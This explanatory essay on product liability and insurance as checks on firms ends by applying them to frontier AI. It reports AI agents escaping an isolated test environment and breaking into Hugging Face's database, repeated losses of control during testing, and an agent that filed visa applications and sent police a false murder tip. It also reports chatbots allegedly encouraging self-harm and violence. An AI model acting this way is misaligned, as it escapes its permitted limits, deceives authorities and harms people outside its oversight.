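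### What happened when aircraft makers stopped being liable

In 1994 Congress exempted the makers of small aircraft from most product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Lawsuits had helped drive some manufacturers out of the business, and manufacturers were still being sued over planes built decades earlier. The exemption also created a good natural experiment. A manufacturer can't redesign an old plane when it turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age is probably due to how owners and pilots behave.

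*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compared a sample of 20,000 aircraft on either side of the age limit, before and after the law, and found that ending liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 11%. A later version, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), put the reduction at 13.6%.

The proposed explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer had more to lose from a crash. They retired old planes sooner and flew much less at night, when accidents are more often fatal. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

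Several checks support the result. Accidents also fell by about 12% among planes that turned 18 in the years after 1994, when the change in the law was no longer a surprise. When Helland and Tabarrok pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no such fall. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a similar estimate, about 15%, but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

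The study does not show that manufacturers take the same care without liability, because the planes in it were built when their makers still expected to be liable for them indefinitely. It measures only how users respond, and it matters most for products whose users can do a lot to prevent accidents. It matters less for pacemakers, because a patient with a faulty one can't take a precaution comparable to not flying at night.

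Liability can also reduce safety by making new products more expensive. Polinsky and Shavell cite research by Randy Nelson and James Drews, who found that strict liability increased the accident rate of small aircraft because it reduced sales of new planes and left people flying older, more dangerous ones.

### Medical implants and the supplier who could pay

Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products caused widespread problems. Patients could get little from Vitek, so many of them sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied it with a polymer. A leading maker of breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued the suppliers of its silicone.

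Unlike a judgment-proof firm, DuPont could pay for harm but had little power to prevent it. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million a year from implant makers but faces a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in claims and legal costs. Its expected cost is $5 million a year, which is more than it earns, so it will stop selling to them. Many suppliers did stop, even to makers whose implants had caused no trouble.

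Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) measured the damage with a difference-in-differences comparison of American patents for implants and for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants because the scandals affected those directly. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to suppliers abroad, so falling demand for implants can't easily explain the whole drop.

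In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later, although the researchers don't claim to measure the law's effect precisely. They estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but don't weigh this against any injuries patients avoided because fewer new implants reached them. They expect similar problems wherever large suppliers of general-purpose inputs serve many small firms that could go bankrupt, and mention AI and robotics as likely examples.

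### Evidence that liability improves safety

In 2010, Polinsky and Shavell found no study showing that product liability had reduced accident rates. The best evidence for a safety benefit has appeared since then. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading medical device firms to the products those firms introduced. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and its competitors introduced fewer new products of the same type. They did not introduce fewer devices of other types or apply for fewer patents.

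The devices they did introduce seem to have been safer. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2024), the two researchers report that devices launched after litigation had fewer and less severe adverse events than those launched before it. Adverse events are an imperfect measure, because the number of reports also depends on how many patients use a device and how readily doctors report problems. Even so, the study covers the products that lawsuits were about, while Priest's broad statistics mostly covered other accidents.

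The contrast with the implant study suggests that the effect of lawsuits depends on whom people sue. Device makers can respond by designing a better device, while polymer suppliers can do little except leave the market.

The amount of liability seems to matter too. Viscusi and Michael Moore found that firms with higher liability costs spent more on research and development, but at very high costs the relationship reversed. This would make sense if moderate liability leads firms to look for safer designs and extreme liability makes them give up on new products. However, the pattern is a correlation, and more research spending doesn't always produce safer products.

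However, Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) found that several state laws limiting liability were associated with fewer accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles. Viscusi puts the reduction at 24,000 deaths between 1981 and 2000. Lower liability costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and people who expected less compensation may have been more careful. But one kind of reform, which changed how courts treat a victim's insurance payments, was associated with more deaths. The study also has the same weakness as Priest's, since most accidental deaths have little to do with defective products, and states that limited liability may have differed in other ways.

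The evidence therefore does not show that more liability always makes products safer. Hylton thinks product liability law probably does more good than harm, though he wants to reform parts of it. His view is compatible with the finding that a large increase in lawsuits did little to make small aircraft safer.

### When the victims are strangers

Nearly all of this research concerns people who used the product. Graham counted deaths among car occupants and left out pedestrians. Pilots choose their planes, and parents or doctors choose a vaccine. Even without liability, the makers of these products could lose sales if buyers thought they were unsafe.

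A company is less likely to lose business for harming strangers than for harming its customers. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a pizza parlour, which will lose business if its pizzas cause food poisoning but will probably keep its customers if its delivery drivers run over pedestrians. The same happened on a much larger scale after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989. Exxon's revenue was $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill and $23.6 billion in the next. Oil prices and other factors also affect revenue, but there was no sign of a mass boycott.

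Liability for harm to strangers also makes a product's price reflect that harm. Suppose a pizza costs $10 to make and deliver, and each delivery causes an average of $1 of harm to pedestrians. Without liability, the pizza sells for $10, and someone who values it at $10.50 will buy it even though its full cost is $11. With liability, the price rises to $11 and that person won't buy it. Well-informed customers would take the $1 of harm into account themselves if it fell on them, but they have little reason to do so when it falls on strangers.

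This is why Polinsky and Shavell see a stronger case for liability to strangers, although they still think that regulation can prevent some of the harm and that lawsuits are expensive.

Moral hazard is also less of a concern, because most bystanders can do little to protect themselves from a product they don't use. But bystanders depend heavily on the firm being able to pay. If the $10 billion disaster would hit only bystanders, the firm with $500 million would not lose sales over it. Preventing the disaster would then save the firm only $2.5 million, so it would still refuse to spend the $4 million.

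## Liability for harm from frontier AI

Lawsuits over suicides, shootings and a cyberattack have begun to test whether liability law works on AI developers. Many of these cases have settled or are only weeks old, so judges have had few chances to decide how existing rules apply.

### The chatbot cases

The best-known case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots often imitate celebrities and fictional characters. She alleged that the platform was responsible for her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. Other families then accused it of showing children sexual content or encouraging self-harm and violence. In early 2026, the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

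In May 2025, before the settlement, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let Garcia sue over the app as a product. Product liability law covers products, but American courts have often treated software as a service and words as ideas. Conway allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its chatbots expressed. A failure to check users' ages would count as design, but a chatbot's opinions about death might not. The ruling only decided which claims could go ahead, and other courts don't have to follow it.

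Most of the newer cases are against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight states announced on 14 October. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI has said it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

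Character.AI became more cautious after families sued. It added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, and in 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. But Senate Democrats were also investigating the company's safety practices that year, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

### What a victim has to prove

Frontier AI has no settled standard of reasonable care for a victim to rely on in a negligence case. A court could look at what other developers do, what experts recommend, or what the company promised to do. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most of the industry didn't use radios yet. AI developers may therefore be liable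 even if all their rivals take the same risks.

The victim must also prove that the developer caused the harm, which is harder when a user acts in between. One woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known about the attack beforehand and had no obligation to warn anyone. Courts often excuse a company when someone else deliberately commits a crime, unless the crime was foreseeable. This defence may be weaker for a chatbot developer than for a book publisher, because a chatbot replies to its user. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" to murder him.

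Even when a chatbot increases self-harm, it can be impossible to prove that it caused any single case. Suppose that out of every million vulnerable users, 10 would harm themselves without a chatbot and 15 with one. The chatbot is responsible for 5 of the 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular case is a third. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, every family would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the five injuries it caused. Chat records can strengthen a family's case because they may show what the chatbot encouraged that user to do.

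Causation may be easier to establish when an autonomous agent does the damage, because the harm does not depend on a user's crime. But the victim still has to find out what happened, and the developer holds most of the records.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

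The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. A company can't reduce its liability just because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

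The directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or loss of data that they don't use for work. A business cannot claim under the directive if an AI agent breaks into its systems. Developers also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. This could protect them from liability for the least understood dangers. The directive also doesn't make a company liable for a product it has not yet put on the market or into service, so it probably doesn't cover harm from a model still in testing.

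The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped victims who had to prove fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that the fault caused the harm. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute describes renewed concern among members of the European Parliament, who think recent incidents have exposed gaps in the protection of people and businesses. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has argued that the EU's existing AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

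### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran in an isolated environment, but the models found a way onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face's production database (City & State PA, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

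California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the state Attorney General's Office, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed safeguards to test the models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

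The state's main theory is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably threatens the health or safety of many people. It suits this case because the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI sold a defective product, and some of the models involved were not on sale. The state also claims, under its Unfair Competition Law, that OpenAI misled its users and the public about how it tested its models.

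Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2019, three companies paid $305 million to settle a long-running California nuisance case over lead paint. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that the lower court had extended nuisance law too far. OpenAI's case is closer to traditional nuisance in one respect, because the danger came from the company's own activity rather than from customers' use of a product.

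*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Counting each of 80 incidents would bring the total to $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI was reportedly spending on its investigation each day, while counting each of a million misled users would bring it to $2.5 billion. An injunction could cost OpenAI more than either amount if it delayed the company's research.

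In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replies that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also points to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. If an attorney general struggles to get the records, an ordinary victim will probably struggle more.

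### Victims who never chose the product

Customers can stop using a chatbot such as ChatGPT if they think it is dangerous, but the people shot at Florida State University had no such choice. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions a similar case in Canada, where British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a school shooting. The province alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

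Polinsky and Shavell's argument for liability to strangers therefore applies strongly to frontier AI, especially since OpenAI's revenue and valuation showed no clear sign of a penalty after the break-in. California similarly argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' experiments.

People who have no contract with a company often cannot sue it in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. If an AI agent cut off a city's electricity, a patient injured in hospital might have a claim, but a shop that lost a week's sales probably would not. Millions of small losses could then go uncompensated even if the developer had enough money to pay for them.

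Third parties can also do more to prevent some AI harms than a pedestrian can to avoid a careless driver. A company can improve its computer security, but it might spend less on security if a developer had to compensate it for every break-in. This is a reason to make careless victims share the loss, as courts commonly do, but a weak reason to free the developer from liability, because few organisations can protect themselves against attacks that use previously unknown flaws.

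### The push for strict liability

Support for a tougher rule grew in autumn 2026. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares strict liability for AI companies to the law on dangerous animals, under which a tiger's owner pays for any injury it causes, however careful the owner was. The article appeared just after Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Neither incident did much harm, but Anthropic discovered them only months later.

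Tiger owners are liable for harm their animals cause, even if they were careful. This rule goes further than strict product liability because the victim doesn't have to prove a defect. Applying it to AI developers would be an advantage where judges don't know which precautions a developer should have taken. Victims would still have to prove that the developer's system caused the harm.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. An earlier bill, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would have classed AI systems as products under federal law.

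Kahn warns that strict liability could discourage open models. The developer of an open model can't supervise the people who download it and may earn nothing from them. Suppose a release is worth $10 million to the developer and $500 million to everyone else, and causes an expected $50 million of harm. Society would gain from the release, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would expect to lose $40 million, so it wouldn't release the model. If the expected harm were $1 billion, strict liability would rightly stop the release. The objection is strongest for models that do a lot of good and little damage, and weakest for those that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

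Another worry is that liability would push AI developers into their customers' businesses. Suppose a developer earns $1 each time a medical advice service uses its model, and each use causes an average of $2 of harm. If the developer must pay for the harm, it will lose an average of $1 per use. It could raise its price to more than $2, but if it can't distinguish careful customers from careless ones, it will charge both the same and drive away some of the careful ones. It may then prefer to run its own medical service, where it can control how doctors and patients use the model. DuPont and other suppliers responded to a similar problem by leaving the implant market. A frontier developer might instead replace its customers, which could make the service safer but leave fewer independent companies.

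### Can developers pay?

Kahn also doubts that strict liability would work, and it could fail because developers run out of money. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. As a guide to the scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by some estimates cost the United States as much as $16 trillion.

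OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion is ten times the cost of Katrina but less than 8% of the cost of the pandemic. On paper, then, the largest developers could pay the damages for most accidents, but clearly not for the worst ones. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would be worth $16 billion to society, but only $1.25 billion to a company with $1.25 trillion to lose. That would still pay for a lot of safety work, so liability would have some effect even for disasters this large.

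A company's valuation also overstates what victims could collect. It mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster could wipe those out by turning customers and governments against the company. The $11 billion OpenAI reportedly raised in November would cover less than a tenth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Google and Meta could pay more easily because they also earn large profits from advertising.

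Character.AI shows how far a valuation can fall. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, and it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with assets of $50 million to $100 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million of debt. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company announced winning bids of just over $32 million for its platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and some other assets. The bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation. If OpenAI's value fell by the same proportion, it would be worth about $65 billion, half the cost of Katrina. The comparison is crude, since Character.AI was small and had always struggled to make money.

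The lawsuits alone didn't bankrupt Character.AI. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames its high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. The company would have lost money even if nobody had sued, because it spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025 while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures the article cites from the news site 404 Media.

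The bankrupt company is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the buyers would not inherit the lawsuits, and people with unpaid claims would have to share the proceeds of the sale with other creditors. The court planned to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

### Charging for near misses

Liability could deter the worst disasters better if courts made developers pay for the risk of one before it happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way to do this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a harm small enough for its developer to pay for, and the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

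Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a minor incident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The developer could pay at most $1 trillion, so victims of the catastrophe could never collect the other $9 trillion. The expected shortfall is 0.01% of $9 trillion, or $900 million. To make the developer expect to pay that amount, a court would have to award $9 billion in punitive damages for the minor incident, because it has only a 10% chance of happening. If the developer halved the chance of catastrophe, the punitive damages would halve too. The developer would then have the same financial reason to reduce the risk as a company that could pay for all the harm.

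The punitive damages Weil proposes would come while the company is still solvent, unlike those imposed after a disaster. They might make sense for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which did limited damage but showed that OpenAI could lose control of hundreds of agents.

The main difficulty is justifying the 0.01% figure, because nobody has good data on the chance of an AI catastrophe and experts disagree by much more than a factor of ten. If one court used 0.001% and another used 0.1%, the awards would be $900 million and $90 billion. Developers would also have more reason to hide minor incidents, and some catastrophes might come without warning. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more, and $9 billion would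 be 9,000 times the compensation for an incident that did $1 million of harm. Congress or the states could change some of these rules, but not the constitutional limit.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman's solution is to make other developers pay what the responsible one can't. If a company caused $1 trillion of harm and could pay only $300 billion, the rest of the industry would have to pay the other $700 billion. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurers, so that policyholders still get paid when an insurer fails.

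Making AI developers share the cost of each other's accidents would leave more money for victims and give developers a reason to watch each other. Friedman hopes they would agree on safety practices, let outsiders audit them, and share tools for controlling AI systems. Companies now have little reason to give such tools away, but they would have one if a rival's accident could cost them billions.

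The two-firm race from the start of this account shows why the agreements are essential. Suppose each firm can pay at most 100 if its product fails, and the losing firm must now pay another 100 towards the harm. The shared bill changes the expected payoffs as follows:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 49 | 48 |
| Fast | Careful | 64 | 63.6 |
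| Careful | Fast | 19.6 | 3.6 |
| Fast | Fast | 40 | 30 |

Under the new rule, the firms gain 18 from both being careful instead of both being fast, up from 9, so they have twice as much reason to make a deal. Without a deal, the race gets slightly worse. A firm with a fast rival now gains 26.4 by being fast instead of careful, up from 20.4, because a careful firm usually loses to a fast one and must now help pay for the fast firm's failures.

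Charging faster firms a larger share could correct this, but the measures of risk Friedman suggests, such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, mostly reflect company size. A developer could therefore double its spending on safety without reducing its share. Developers may also be unable to see what their rivals are doing. An agreement among them could break competition law, so Friedman would include an explicit exemption. The industry's combined wealth would still fall short in a bad enough disaster, especially one that caused the value of every AI company to collapse at once.

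Friedman considers the objection that sharing liability creates moral hazard, since each company would know that others will pay for part of its mistakes. The simplest answer is to charge the others only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. Friedman is wary of always applying this rule, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety breakthrough, or might lose its staff and technology to a less careful company. An alternative is to let the developer survive and repay its rivals over time. Either approach depends on victims being able to win their cases, since rivals would owe nothing until a court had found a developer liable.

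## Insurance as a check on unsafe firms

Firms pay damages only after harm has occurred, and a bankrupt firm may never pay them. Insurers collect premiums in advance, and if they charge risky firms more than safe ones, the risk of a future lawsuit becomes a yearly expense that a firm can reduce by taking more care. But a firm that knows its insurer will pay for accidents may also take less care.

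The firm described earlier, with $500 million in assets, refused to spend $4 million a year to cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, because doing so saved it only $2.5 million. If the law made it buy $2 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it. The precaution would then save the firm $12.5 million a year, $10 million in premiums plus the original $2.5 million, so the firm would take it.

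This works only if the insurer notices the precaution and charges less for it. If the premium is $20 million either way, the firm will still refuse to take it. Insurance could even make a larger firm more dangerous. A firm with $10 billion in assets would take the precaution if it were uninsured, but with full cover at a fixed price it would have no financial reason to. This is moral hazard again, and insurers have to overcome it before they can make anyone safer.

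### How insurers influence safety

A deductible makes the firm pay the first part of any loss, which gives it some reason to stay careful. An insurer can also inspect the firm, insist on precautions, refuse to pay if the firm breaks the terms, or refuse to cover it. Where the law or a bank requires insurance, being refused coverage can force the firm to close.

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can regulate some kinds of safety better than governments do, because insurers have better information. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of the article, adds that competition rewards insurers for finding cheap ways to reduce risk. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills, and product liability insurers review designs and warnings. Car insurers often give a 20% discount for Lojack, a transmitter that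 helps to recover stolen cars. Lojack also discourages thieves from stealing other people's cars, which benefits an insurer that covers many cars but not the individual owner who installs it. American car insurers jointly fund crash tests for a similar reason.

Other researchers think insurers rarely do this well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the objections of Kenneth Abraham, Daniel Schwarcz and other sceptics. An insurer that spends money to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival, which can offer them a lower premium because it hasn't paid for the improvement. Insurers competing for market share may charge risky customers too little. They can also save money by preventing lawsuits instead of harm. For example, insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating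 their staff better.

Evidence from car insurance is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that insurance made drivers less careful. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them, in return for a possible discount, became 30% safer. Those drivers were already safer than average, so monitoring might work less well on drivers who would rather avoid it.

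Trout asks whether insurance makes people safer than liability alone would, after allowing for moral hazard. If being insured makes a firm careless enough to cause two extra accidents a year, but the insurer's inspections prevent three, insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect". If the inspections prevent only one, insurance adds an accident a year. Insurance can therefore improve on liability only where something already makes firms too careless, such as a race with rivals, a lack of money to pay damages, or managers who ignore rare disasters.

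Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI risks, but completed the research before joining and without money from the company. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and two AIUC founders, Dattani and Kvist, argues for the same approach. The company would probably benefit if governments came to rely on insurance. But Trout sees little reason for governments to intervene in the market for smaller AI risks, where companies like AIUC compete.

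### Nuclear power

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators carry liability insurance, settled who would be liable and promised government help with losses above the limit. Insurers shared the risk through a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the required insurance.

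The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it rates riskier. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, so the inspectors seem able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

Insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well, although they had very few accidents to learn from. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. A major government report had put the figure at one in 20,000 years. For $100 million of cover, the insurers' estimate implies an expected cost of $250,000 a year per reactor, compared with $5,000 for the government's. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Some of that accuracy may have been luck, because insurers tend to charge more when they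 are unsure, whatever the true risk.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979 despite good insurance pricing and a 1975 rule that made every nuclear operator help pay for a large accident at any other plant. The rule was much like Friedman's plan for AI developers. Operators would owe money only after an accident, and they did little to police one another before Three Mile Island. After it, they set up a body to review one another's safety. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer that its customers own), now covers only members of that body and uses its inspections to set premiums.

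*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. This is plausible, but the regulator and the operators were also pressing for safety at the time, so it is hard to say how much insurance contributed.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers the cost of data breaches, ransom demands and other attacks on a company's computers. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the market grow. Officials hoped insurers would spread good security practices faster than the government could. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that this didn't happen.

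Most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They check its security with long questionnaires, which miss important details. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers could test the systems themselves, but this is expensive, and customers who find it intrusive can switch to a less demanding insurer. A company that spends a million dollars on better security may therefore pay the same premium as before.

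Insurers also found it hard to learn from past cyberattacks, because companies kept many of them secret and attackers kept changing their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. After an attack, the lawyers insurers provide sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because people suing the company could use the record in court. The lack of a record makes the next attack harder to prevent.

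Trout replies that cyber insurers have judged the total risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, they paid out only 32% of what they collected in premiums. Trout attributes the later jump in claims to the pandemic, when attackers exploited the hurried move to working from home. But if the surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can't explain all of it. In any case, an insurer can profit from careless customers if it charges them enough.

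Insurers have improved since then. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says such measures became standard because insurers were nervous. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers demand these measures, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which ones work best.

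### When insurance is most likely to work

Trout uses cases like these to identify the conditions in which insurance makes firms safer. Insurance works better when everyone knows who will be liable and claims arrive soon after the harm. Asbestos victims sued decades after they breathed in the dust, too late for higher premiums to change how anyone had handled it. Fast-changing technology and deliberate attacks make insurance less effective because past claims become a poor guide to future ones. Strict liability works better than negligence because it gives an insurer less to gain from hiding evidence that its customer was careless.

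Insurers also inspect a few large customers more closely than many small ones. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on one company can afford to send engineers to inspect it. If it has instead sold $100,000 of cover to each of 20,000 shops, it has the same amount at stake but can't inspect them all. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

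Specialist insurers tend to improve safety more than general ones because they know the industry, and mutuals have the best record. Members of a mutual share the savings from every accident they prevent, so they have a reason to watch one another. It can also help if one insurer covers a whole industry, because no competitor can copy its safety research and take its customers. But under a negligence rule, such an insurer might hold safety back. Courts often judge a firm's care by what the rest of the industry does, so the insurer could limit its losses by discouraging new precautions that would raise the standard for everyone.

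Trout concludes that insurance is most useful against rare, catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers. Firms learn quickly from frequent faults, and customers already push firms to fix them. Research on pollution broadly fits this view. Insurance seems to have reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from waste tanks, but it helped only weakly at best with small, frequent releases and sometimes made things worse.

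One of Trout's examples of a catastrophic accident was an AI model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The break-in at Hugging Face the following July was similar but did less damage.

### The AI insurance market

At the end of 2025, AI developers mostly relied on ordinary business insurance, such as policies for professional mistakes or for injuries and property damage. Few of these policies mentioned AI. Brokers generally expected them to cover the small harms that AI had caused so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright infringement. According to Trout, the policies offered less protection against catastrophes, because they almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment for any single error.

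Insurers were also starting to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. This left a gap in coverage for specialists such as AIUC, Armilla AI and Testudo to fill, along with a few established insurers, including Munich Re. AIUC offers its insurance alongside a standard for AI agents. A business wary of an unfamiliar AI product can take the insurance as a sign that somebody independent has checked it. But these policies covered small and medium-sized accidents, mostly ones that would harm the customer.

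The largest developers needed far more cover than this. In January 2026, Trout reported that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy enough because insurers were reluctant to take on their multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Google and Microsoft own captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set money aside for losses, but it is a poor check on the company that owns it.

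After talking to insurers, Trout thought that a few might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that they would probably refuse limits much above $500 million. If every claim reached the limit, an insurer charging these premiums would break even with one claim every 10 to 17 years. At typical cyber premiums of 0.05% to 0.5%, it would break even with one every 200 to 2,000 years. The incidents of summer 2026 have probably not made insurers more willing to cover AI catastrophes.

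### Pricing a risk with no history

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to use. If five developers go three years without one, an insurer has 15 company-years of experience. Even if each developer had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 46% chance of seeing none in that time. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the annual risk is 0.1% rather than 5%, although the fair premium would be 50 times higher at 5%. The models also change so quickly that the early years might be a poor guide to the risk in later ones.

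Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. AI systems are even harder to assess, and most insurers don't have the experts to do it. Many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that premiums will again depend on a firm's size and industry, so developers won't save money by spending more on safety. They would prefer governments to require developers to report harms and carry out audits and tests.

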